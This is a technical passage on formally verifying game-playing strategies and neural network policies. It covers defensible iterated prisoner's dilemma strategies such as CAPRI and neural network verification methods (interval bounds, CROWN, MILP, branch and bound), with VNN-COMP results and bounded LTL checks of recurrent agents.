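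Grim trigger is also defensible, because it never cooperates again after its first loss. Win-stay-lose-shift is not defensible, because against always-defect it alternates between CD and DD and falls 5 points further behind its opponent every two rounds. Always-defect is defensible but not nice, so proving that a strategy is defensible does not prove that it is nice. Murase and Baek count −1 for each CD and +1 for each DC, so the result holds for any payoffs where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than being exploited.

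A similar test applies to strategies that randomize. Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be the probabilities that a one-round-memory strategy cooperates after CC, CD, DC and DD. According to *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the strategy never loses to any opponent in the long run if p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1. A policy that samples its actions from a softmax always has p4 above zero, so it fails the test, but its losses can be small. For example, a policy that cooperates with probability 0.001 after CD and after DD loses to always-defect by only 0.005 points per round.

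The graph grows with the number of players. With n players, the other n − 1 have 2^(n−1) possible combinations of moves, so every state has that many outgoing arrows. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) applies the same search for negative loops to this larger graph.

### All strategies that remember three rounds

Defensible strategies tend to punish, which makes it hard for them to sustain cooperation when players make mistakes. Murase and Baek looked for defensible strategies that can still do so. They called a strategy efficient if, when both players use it and each occasionally plays the wrong move by accident, the share of rounds in which both cooperate approaches 100% as the error rate approaches zero. Tit-for-tat is not efficient because a single mistake starts a cycle of alternating defections.

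Efficiency is also a graph property. When both players use the same strategy and make no mistakes, each state has one successor, and play ends up in one of a few loops. Murase and Baek's algorithm adds arrows for single mistakes, then for double mistakes and so on, until the graph shows whether play settles into mutual cooperation or moves away from it. They also required the strategy to earn strictly more than an unconditional cooperator when the two meet. Otherwise, unconditional cooperators could spread through a population by chance, and defectors could then invade.

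| Rounds remembered | Histories | Deterministic strategies | Efficient and defensible | Also beat always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 7,018,265,885,034 | 4,261,844,305,281 |

At a billion strategies per second, checking all 2^64 one at a time would take almost 600 years. Murase and Baek instead discarded strategies in sets. They started with an empty table and filled in one action at a time, so each partly filled table stood for all the strategies that agree with it. A history has no outgoing arrows until its action is filled in. If the arrows already present formed a negative loop, every strategy in the set contained that loop, so they could discard the whole set.

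With a memory of one round, two decisions determine whether a strategy is defensible. Cooperating after CD creates a negative loop from CD to itself, which rules out half of the 16 strategies. Cooperating after DD creates a loop between DD and CD, which rules out half of the rest. The remaining four are defensible whatever they do after CC and DC, because none of them can lose 5 again before winning 5 back. With a memory of three rounds, a single decision removes 2^63 strategies. If a player cooperates after three rounds of cooperating while the opponent defected, the same history recurs and the opponent can exploit the player forever. The order of decisions matters because one decision can remove so many strategies. Murase and Baek first filled in the histories that end in CD, since those carry losses. They also updated the table of lowest totals after each decision instead of recomputing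 it, and they alternated between the two criteria because few strategies meet both.

From the survivors, they picked out one that is simple enough to state in words. They named it CAPRI after its five rules:

1. Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment: after defecting by mistake, keep cooperating while the other player retaliates.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
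4. Recover: when either player has cooperated during mutual defection, cooperate.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The table behind these rules prescribes cooperation in 14 of the 64 histories. If Bob defects by mistake while he and Alice are cooperating, Alice defects once, Bob accepts it, and both cooperate in the next round. No defensible strategy can recover faster, since Alice has to defect at least once. About 21% of the 4.26 trillion strategies in the last column of the table recover the same way.

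Treating the CAPRI table as a graph is enough to check the formulas for niceness, retaliation and forgiveness. If CAPRI starts as if the previous three rounds had been mutual cooperation, it is nice, and it retaliates immediately after every defection by its opponent as long as it makes no mistakes itself. In two of its 64 histories, CAPRI cooperates right after the opponent has defected, but it can reach those histories only after making a mistake itself. A verifier that ignores reachability would therefore wrongly report a violation in error-free play, although the violation is real if mistakes are allowed.

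If an opponent defects exactly twice and then cooperates forever, CAPRI defects forever. Its memory fills up with three defections of its own and three cooperative moves by the opponent. Under rule 5, CAPRI defects after this history, which reproduces the same history. The opponent can escape the loop only by defecting again, for instance twice before it resumes cooperating. CAPRI does return to cooperation after a single defection, which it punishes once, and after three defections in a row, under rule 4. Because of the two-defection case, it fails the forgiveness formula for every number of cooperative rounds. Murase and Baek note that CAPRI is closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat, and the loop illustrates this similarity.

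### Strategies found by evolution

Harper and colleagues used evolutionary and related algorithms to train lookup tables, finite-state machines and small neural networks to score higher on average against more than 170 opponents. In a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, trained strategies took the top eleven places by median score. They report that the best performers never defect first, based on how often these strategies cooperated in each round against the others in the tournament.

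Proving that a finite machine is nice takes much less play. In a game against a constant cooperator, a machine with 16 states must return to an earlier state within 16 moves, and from then on its play repeats. A machine that cooperates for 17 rounds will therefore cooperate forever in this game, so it is nice. The strategy with the highest median score is a lookup table that uses the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Its memory depth is infinite because it always uses the opening moves, but the same argument applies because the table has only 64 entries.

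Retaliation and defensibility require the whole graph. Glynatsi (2017), in *Representing Evolved Sophisticated strategies using Tikz*, printed the complete table of an evolved machine with eight states, which makes it possible to do the check by hand. The machine starts in state 0 with cooperation. No path from there reaches states 2 and 7, which leaves six:

| State | Reply and next state if the opponent cooperates | Reply and next state if the opponent defects |
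|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, to 0 | C, to 3 |
| 1 | D, to 5 | C, to 0 |
| 3 | D, to 4 | D, to 6 |
| 4 | C, to 3 | D, to 1 |
| 5 | C, to 6 | D, to 3 |
| 6 | D, to 6 | D, to 6 |

The machine is nice because it stays in state 0, cooperating, until the opponent defects. After the first defection, it cooperates for one more round and then defects whatever the opponent does, so it violates the formula for immediate retaliation but satisfies the version with a two-round deadline. If the opponent defects twice in a row from state 0, the machine ends up in state 6 and never cooperates again.

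The machine is not defensible. An opponent that repeats the moves D, C, D, D meets the replies C, C, D, D and returns the machine to state 0 every four rounds. The opponent earns 10 points per cycle and the machine earns 5. A tournament could easily miss this pattern, because it appears only when an opponent repeats those four moves in order. The opponent would still do better by cooperating steadily, which earns an average of 3 points per round, compared with 2.5 for this cycle. A second loop test weights each arrow by the opponent's payoff minus 3. No loop in the graph has a positive total, so no opponent can average more than 3 against this machine in the long run. That bound matters more than the failed defensibility test to someone deciding whether the machine gives its partners a reason to cooperate.

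One of Harper and colleagues' trained strategies chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.5217 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.121 after DD. The probability after DD violates the condition p4 = 0. Against always-defect, the strategy cooperates in about 20% of rounds and falls behind by about one point per round. Harper and colleagues trained it to maximize its own average score, so training gave it no incentive to avoid losing individual matches.

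### Strategies found by Q-learning

Q-learning stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, if the state is the outcome of the previous round, the learner has eight estimates, two for each of four states. Once learning stops, its policy is a list of four actions, one per state. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied such learners playing against copies of themselves in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Learning can settle only at always-defect, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. They proved that a learner without random exploration moves from always-defect to win-stay-lose-shift if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. They also trained a small neural network, which reached win-stay-lose-shift too. That network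 receives only four different inputs, so evaluating it on each one gives its complete policy.

The graph for win-stay-lose-shift contains the negative loop described above, so a pair of these learners can cooperate with each other and still lose steadily to an outsider that always defects. The starting state also matters, because a learned table doesn't specify an opening move. Bertrand and colleagues begin play as if both players had just defected. Win-stay-lose-shift is nice because it cooperates from that state, but a grim trigger table isn't nice, since it defects in every round.

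Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used graphs to check learned tables, but only against each other. After a million rounds of learning, he fixed both players' tables and computed how play moves among the four states. He counted a pair as cooperative if mutual defection does not last forever and neither player, from any starting state, ends up exploited more than half the time. Most cooperative pairs were two unconditional cooperators, two win-stay-lose-shift players, or two players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

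The result changes when the opponent can play any strategy. If mutual defection (DD) doesn't last, at least one of the two players cooperates after it, and always-defect can outscore any one-round-memory strategy that does so. Every pair that meets Schaefer's definition therefore contains at least one player that an outsider could exploit. Schaefer studied when learners come to cooperate with each other, so this isn't a flaw in his analysis, but it limits what we can conclude from his label about either player alone.

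### The need for a finite list of states

All of these checks begin with a list of states. For a feed-forward network that reads the last ten rounds, the list has 4^10, or about a million, possible inputs, and a computer can evaluate the network on each. Floyd–Warshall would need about 10^18 steps on a graph of that size, but the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which processes one arrow at a time, finds negative loops in at most about 2 × 10^12. At 20 rounds the list has more than a trillion entries, and at 50 it has about 10^30. Other networks take inputs with no natural limit. Those that Harper and colleagues evolved receive the round number and running totals of both players' moves, which grow as the game goes on.

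A recurrent network has no explicit list of states, because its hidden state consists of real numbers. If a computer stores each of 32 hidden values in 32 bits, the number of possible hidden states is finite but as large as 2^1024. The number that lead to different behavior cannot be read off the weights. If it were known, exhaustive testing would be enough. By a standard result in automata theory, a machine with at most N states that matches tit-for-tat on every sequence of N opponent moves matches it forever. Crayton's test on sequences of ten moves would then be a complete proof for any network with at most ten distinct states. The network whose hidden unit drifts upward by 0.001 per round has about a thousand, and it passes the ten-move test. One approach is to extract a finite machine from the network and prove that the two agree. The other is to reason directly about ranges of hidden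 values, which starts with bounding a network's output over a given set of inputs.

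## Bounding the decisions of a single network

Let s_C(x) and s_D(x) be a network's scores for cooperating and defecting on input x. The difference m(x) = s_C(x) − s_D(x) is the margin for cooperation. If m(x) is positive for every x in a given set X, the network's one-step decision is to cooperate on the whole set. Verifying retaliation means showing that s_D(x) − s_C(x) is positive for every x in a set of inputs that all record a defection by the other player.

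If the input is only the last pair of moves, X has at most four members, and four evaluations are enough to check the property. When observations are continuous or noisy, X has infinitely many members, so evaluating them one by one is impossible. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that steers by laser distance readings. With an obstacle straight ahead, its policy must never choose "forward", and X contains every input whose readings differ from the expected ones by no more than the sensor noise. The robot can also turn left or right, and the policy avoids "forward" whenever either of these scores higher. Which one does so may vary across X, so a verifier has to bound the larger of their two margins over "forward".

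Sets also help when inputs are discrete but too numerous to list. A feed-forward network that reads the last 20 rounds has 40 inputs, each 0 or 1. To check that the network retaliates, a verifier can fix the input for the opponent's latest move at "defect" and let the other 39 take any value from 0 to 1. If the margin for defection is positive on this whole box, the network defects after all 2^39 (about 550 billion) histories that end in a defection by the opponent. The box also contains values such as 0.5 that match no history, so the network may retaliate after every such history even if the proof fails.

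### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and each input with a negative weight takes its highest. The opposite choice gives the highest value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output. The method takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

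Take a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. They record what share of its quota each player took from a common resource in the last round, x1 for the agent and x2 for the other player. The network computes

y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), m = 1.5 − y1 − y2

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so y1 and y2 lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove cooperation, and it does not provide an input on which the network defects.

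No such input exists. The sum y1 + y2 equals the distance between x1 and x2, which is at most 1, so the margin never falls below 0.5. Both y1 and y2 could equal 1 only if x1 and x2 each exceeded the other by 1. Interval propagation allows this combination because it keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores how the units depend on each other. In a deep network the error grows from layer to layer, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

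### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves part of the connection by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u. If l ≥ 0, the output is simply z, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0. Only *unstable* units, with l < 0 < u, need an approximation. For these,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range.

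*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses lines of this kind and also handles activation functions other than the ReLU. CROWN starts from the formula for the margin and works backward layer by layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that the margin subtracts with its upper line, and each ReLU that the margin adds with its lower line. This leaves a linear function of the inputs. Over a box, the function is lowest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients identify which one.

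In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the margin is at least 0.5, so the network always cooperates on this set. This also rules out retaliation, because the set includes the case where the other player took its whole quota and the agent took nothing.

The lower lines affect the upper bound on the margin m. With slopes α1 and α2, the bound is m ≤ 1.5 + |α1 − α2|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give 2.5, while equal slopes give 1.5, the exact maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) explains in an application to electricity grids. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and still give a sound result.

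### Splitting into cases

Intervals also succeed on the example if the verifier checks the two signs of x1 − x2 separately. If x1 ≥ x2, then y2 = 0 and y1 is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The other case is symmetric.

A verifier can split the input ranges instead. Cutting the range of x1 in half raises the interval bound from −0.5 to 0, which still allows a tie. Cutting both ranges in half gives four boxes, each with a bound of 0.5. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on the signs of unstable ReLUs.

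*Branch and bound* combines splitting with a fast bounding method. The verifier bounds the margin on the whole set, splits the set if the bound is not positive, and repeats this on each part. It drops a part once its bound is positive, and it stops with a counterexample if it finds an input with a negative margin. A small change to the example shows why splitting is necessary. Suppose y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the rest is unchanged. The upper lines now add up to x1 + 0.5, which can reach 1.5, so linear relaxation proves only m ≥ 0, although the true minimum is still 0.5.

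The verifier first splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 ≤ x2, then y1 = 0, and the upper line for y2 gives a margin of at least 0.5, which settles this case. If x1 ≥ x2, the bound remains 0, and the verifier has to split again on the sign of x1 + x2 − 1. Both of the resulting parts have a bound of 0.5, so the proof needs three cases instead of the four that two ReLUs allow. With more unstable units, the feasibility of verification depends on how much work the verifier saves by dropping parts early.

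### The exact encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU network exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z), where l ≤ z ≤ u, with a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and four constraints:

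y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y to be 0. If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) force y to equal z. A solver then minimizes the margin subject to the constraints of all units. For the modified example, it returns 0.5 and an input that attains it, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If the minimum were negative, that input would be a counterexample. The encoding can also require the 40 inputs of the 20-round network to be 0 or 1, which excludes values that match no history.

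If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The constraints then allow everything between the ReLU and the upper line that CROWN uses, so the linear program also gives 0 for the modified example.

Tight values of the constants l and u make the MILP faster to solve. *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) notes that interval arithmetic is the simplest way to obtain these constants. Its experiments instead solve two linear programs per unit, which takes extra computation but often reduces the overall running time. Tighter bounds also show that more units are stable, and stable units need no whole-number variable. The number of unstable units limits the method. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), even powerful commercial solvers generally fail to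 produce accurate bounds when there are hundreds of them.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard because a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

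A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only if b = 1 and a = c = 0, which is exactly when ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so it equals 1 only if no clause fails. Because the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, a second output detects fractional values by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The 3-SAT problem has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

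An unstable ReLU has two cases, so 300 of them could in principle produce 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. This count is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables to test verifiers, and in 2026 four tools solved all of them.

### What current verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

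The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances (94%). The table shows its results on seven groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
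| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter counts predict difficulty poorly. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of the properties tested on it let only a few pixels change. Transformers with about 70,000 parameters were much harder, since their attention layers contain operations that are not piecewise linear. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT, which placed third overall, failed to solve 72 of its 80 instances. The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the creators of the transformer and CIFAR-100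 sets removed instances that simple methods could already prove.

ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to the policies in a repeated game. Its networks have 300 hidden units and choose among five turn instructions for an aircraft. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues noted that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to find the smallest input change that alters a decision in a network of this size. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled most ACAS Xu instances in under three seconds.

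Much of this success comes from branching. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, whereas α,β-CROWN proved all 139. Across the main track, SuperSimple solved 46% of instances.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, also measured how often the winning tool fails on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties (5%), and on 14% of the properties for one network.

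Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances with no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it over two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 instances, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organizers added benchmarks between the two competitions, so the higher count in 2026 does not measure progress.

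A "proved" verdict can be wrong if the software that produced it is faulty. α,β-CROWN incurred one penalty in the main track, on a set of networks that its own developers had built with hidden counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. The creators of that set had already removed most instances with counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

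Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because most verifiers reason about real numbers while networks run on finite-precision hardware. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proved margin of 0.5 leaves ample room for rounding errors, but a margin of 10^−9 might not.

### Mapping where a policy misbehaves

Marzari and colleagues compare tools on policies trained by reinforcement learning for aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks that choose among discrete actions, and the properties concern the effect of sensor noise on a single decision. The tools perform similarly on a standard ACAS Xu property, but on the other policies, methods based on bound propagation outpace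 exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

The survey also covers the harder task of computing the set of all inputs on which a policy takes a forbidden action. In a social dilemma, this set would show which observations lead an agent to defect. Exact enumeration is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, so researchers have developed approximate methods. In the table, coverage is the share of this set that a method finds.

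| Method | Policy | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Vertical collision avoidance | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | Vertical collision avoidance | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe | Vertical collision avoidance | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| PREMAP | Aircraft formation | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| RF-ProVe | Aircraft formation | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration and missed 9.2% of the region. RF-ProVe is even faster, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Covering 90% of the region may be enough for a developer who wants to retrain a policy where it fails, but it is not enough to prove that an agent is nice, because the only unprovoked defections could lie in the part the method missed. A proof needs an outer bound, a region certain to contain every forbidden input, and that region must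 be empty.

### From one decision to a course of play

A one-step check treats every input in X as possible, whether or not it can arise in play. Suppose the constant in the original example were 0.8 instead of 1.5. The verifier would find that the network defects at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, when the agent has taken its whole quota and the other player has taken nothing. If neither player ever takes more than 60% of its quota, this input never arises, and the margin is at least 0.2 on the inputs that remain. But the one-step check cannot establish the 60% limit, because that limit depends on how both agents behave over time.

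Recurrent policies make the problem worse, because their hidden state is part of the input. Marzari and colleagues point out that ranges of hidden values usually include states that no history of play produces. A verifier may then report a violation that can't happen, or fail to prove a property that holds. They add that even with a test for which hidden states can occur, it would still be intractable to describe the unsafe ones exactly.

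The check also doesn't cover what happens after the chosen action, though for some properties this does no harm. If the network that reads the last 20 rounds defects on every input whose latest entry is a defection by the opponent, and its opening inputs pass the same check, then it retaliates immediately after every defection in a game of any length. This holds because every input that follows a defection has been checked. For the recurrent network with the drifting hidden unit, however, a verifier can correctly prove that the network cooperates whenever that unit lies between 0 and 1, yet the unit eventually leaves that range and the network defects. Detecting this requires bounding the next hidden state as well as the action, and carrying the bounds from round to round.

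## Checking agents over a fixed number of rounds

Carrying bounds from one round to the next requires a model of everything that can influence the next round: the game state, each agent's observations, and each network's memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, defines such a model for any number of agents, with or without memory.

### The loop

At step t the environment is in a state x(t), which is a list of numbers. Each agent i receives an observation o_i(t) that depends on this state. Its network combines the observation with the hidden state h_i(t) and produces an action and the next hidden state:

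(a_i(t), h_i(t+1)) = r_i(o_i(t), h_i(t))

The environment then moves to one of the states that the agents' actions allow:

x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a_1(t), …, a_s(t))

The function τ returns a set of possible next states without assigning them probabilities. These states can represent the effects of wind, a human pilot or an opponent who may do anything. The starting state and starting hidden values may also come from sets. A path, which corresponds to a course of play, is one sequence of states and hidden values that the rules allow.

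In a model of a trained agent playing the prisoner's dilemma, the state records both players' latest moves and whether the game has just begun. The agent observes the opponent's move, and τ returns two possible next states, one for each move the opponent could make. If the opponent is also a trained network, τ returns only one state.

The method requires that linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", can describe the networks, the observations and τ. ReLU networks and the rules of the prisoner's dilemma meet this condition exactly. The physics of a swinging pole or a landing spacecraft involves sines and cosines, so the researchers replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations. Their proofs for those tasks therefore apply to the approximated physics.

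### Why an algorithm can always decide bounded formulas

A formula is bounded if it concerns a fixed number of steps. For example, this formula requires agent i to retaliate immediately after any defection in the first three rounds:

(d_j → X d_i) ∧ X (d_j → X d_i) ∧ XX (d_j → X d_i)

X (φ ∧ ψ) means the same as X φ ∧ X ψ, and ¬X φ means the same as X ¬φ, so we can move every X inward until the formula combines statements of the form "after t steps, c·x ≤ d", where c·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

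MILP constraints can express one round of the loop. Describing t rounds takes at most t + 1 times as many variables as describing one, so the problem stays finite. A solver then looks for values that satisfy both these constraints and the negation of the formula. Any such values form a counterexample, and if none exist, the formula holds on every path. No algorithm can decide every formula about all future rounds.

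The published proof has a gap because it decides "φ or ψ" by combining separate verdicts on φ and ψ, which can give the wrong answer. For example, when the opponent may do anything, tit-for-tat satisfies neither "i cooperates in round 2" nor "i defects in round 2", but it does satisfy "i cooperates or defects in round 2". The theorem still holds, because the solver can check the negation of the whole formula as one set of constraints.

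### Bound propagation through time

The faster of the researchers' two algorithms extends interval or linear bounds from a single decision to the whole loop. It starts with a box that contains every possible starting state and hidden value, then bounds one full step, from observation through action to the next state. The resulting box is certain to contain everything reachable at step 1, and it becomes the input for step 2. The algorithm repeats this up to step t, then tests whether c·x ≤ d holds throughout the final box.

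To be sound, this test must use the largest value of c·x on the box, which lies at a corner that depends on the signs of the weights in c. The published pseudocode checks only two corners, the one where every entry is lowest and the one where every entry is highest. Suppose x1 and x2 count the defections of i and j, both range from 0 to 1, and the property is x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The difference is 0 at both corners, so the test passes, but the difference is 1 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

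The researchers illustrate the algorithm with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can take new values between 0 and 1 at every step, and an output z that it carries to the next step:

y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z(t) = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z(t−1)), z(0) = 0

The property to prove is z ≤ 2. In fact z stays at 0, because x1 + x2 is never smaller than x2 − x1, so y2 is always at least as large as y1. Interval bounds only put y1 between 0 and 1 and y2 between 0 and 2, which would allow z to grow by 1 at every step. Linear relaxation replaces y1 with its upper line, (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which lowers the bound on growth to 0.5 per step.

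| Step | Interval bounds on z | Linear bounds on z | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 |

Interval bounds prove the property at steps 1 and 2 but not at step 3. The paper says the network violates the property at step 3, but the correct verdict is "unknown", which is also what its algorithm returns, because the bounds show only that z is at most 3. Linear bounds prove the property up to step 4 but not at step 5.

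The bounds also grow at every step for the network that defects in round 1,001 because a hidden unit drifts upward. In that network the hidden unit's value does increase, but here the growth in the bounds comes from the method. The bounds alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Recursive MILP

The second algorithm uses exact constraints instead of boxes. To describe step t, it describes step t − 1 in the same way, then adds variables for the new state and hidden values, with constraints that make them the result of one step of the loop. The recursion ends at step 0, where the constraints define the allowed starting values. The solver then maximizes c·x at step t. For the small network, it finds that z is at most 0 at step 3, which proves z ≤ 2.

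An exact check can take a lot of computation, because every ReLU can need its own whole-number variable at every step. The small network has three ReLUs, so three steps need nine variables, which allow 2^9 = 512 combinations. Bound propagation can remove some of these variables. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, y2 always equals x1 + x2 and needs no whole-number variable, which leaves six variables and 64 combinations. The researchers call this technique adaptive splitting. Their program tries bound propagation first, and if the result is "unknown", it uses the bounds to simplify the MILP.

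### Earlier versions of the method

The method grew out of several years of work at Imperial College London. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) studied a ReLU network whose actions change what it observes next. They knew of no earlier method for giving guarantees about such a loop. Their agent had no memory, and its environment was deterministic. They used MILP to determine whether the system could reach an unwanted state, for example when a network applies torque to keep a pendulum upright.

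Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, added memory by unrolling the network. They made one copy of the recurrent network for each step and fed each copy's hidden values into the next, which produced a feed-forward network that existing tools could check. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n units, and conclude that unrolling works only for small networks and few steps. Unrolling Crayton's 32-unit networks over ten rounds adds 288 units.

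Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, returned to agents without memory but let the environment move to any of several next states. They proved that checking whether such a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete. Roughly, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, then replaced unrolling with the recursive MILP for a single recurrent agent. The 2025 work added several agents, nested formulas and the use of bounds to simplify the MILP.

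### Results on Lunar Lander and Simple Spread

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags in wind that the model leaves unspecified. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units and chose either to fire one of three engines or to do nothing. The researchers checked whether the craft's tilt after t steps was below a limit of 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The table shows the range of run times, in seconds, across the three tilt limits. Each run had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

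| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | Recursive MILP with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | timed out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Unrolling ran out of time from step 6 on. Bound propagation alone settled every instance at steps 1 and 2 and one of the three at step 3, and all later instances needed the MILP. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* reports that adding bounds speeds up the larger instances by around an order of magnitude, but the measured speed-up for 8 to 10 steps is between 1.4 and 4 times.

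Between steps 5 and 10, the run time of the newest method grew by an average of 51% to 62% per step, depending on the tilt limit. At that rate, 20 steps would take more than six hours and 50 steps more than a century. Each instance also covers only the tilt at step t, so proving that the tilt stays below the limit throughout the first ten steps takes ten checks.

The solver's answers are exact only up to a numerical tolerance. Akintunde and colleagues note that Gurobi, the solver used in both their work and the 2025 experiments, accepts constraint violations of up to 10^−6 by default. If a recurrent network doubled its hidden values at every step, such an error could grow to about 0.001 after ten steps, so a proof would need a larger margin than that to be reliable.

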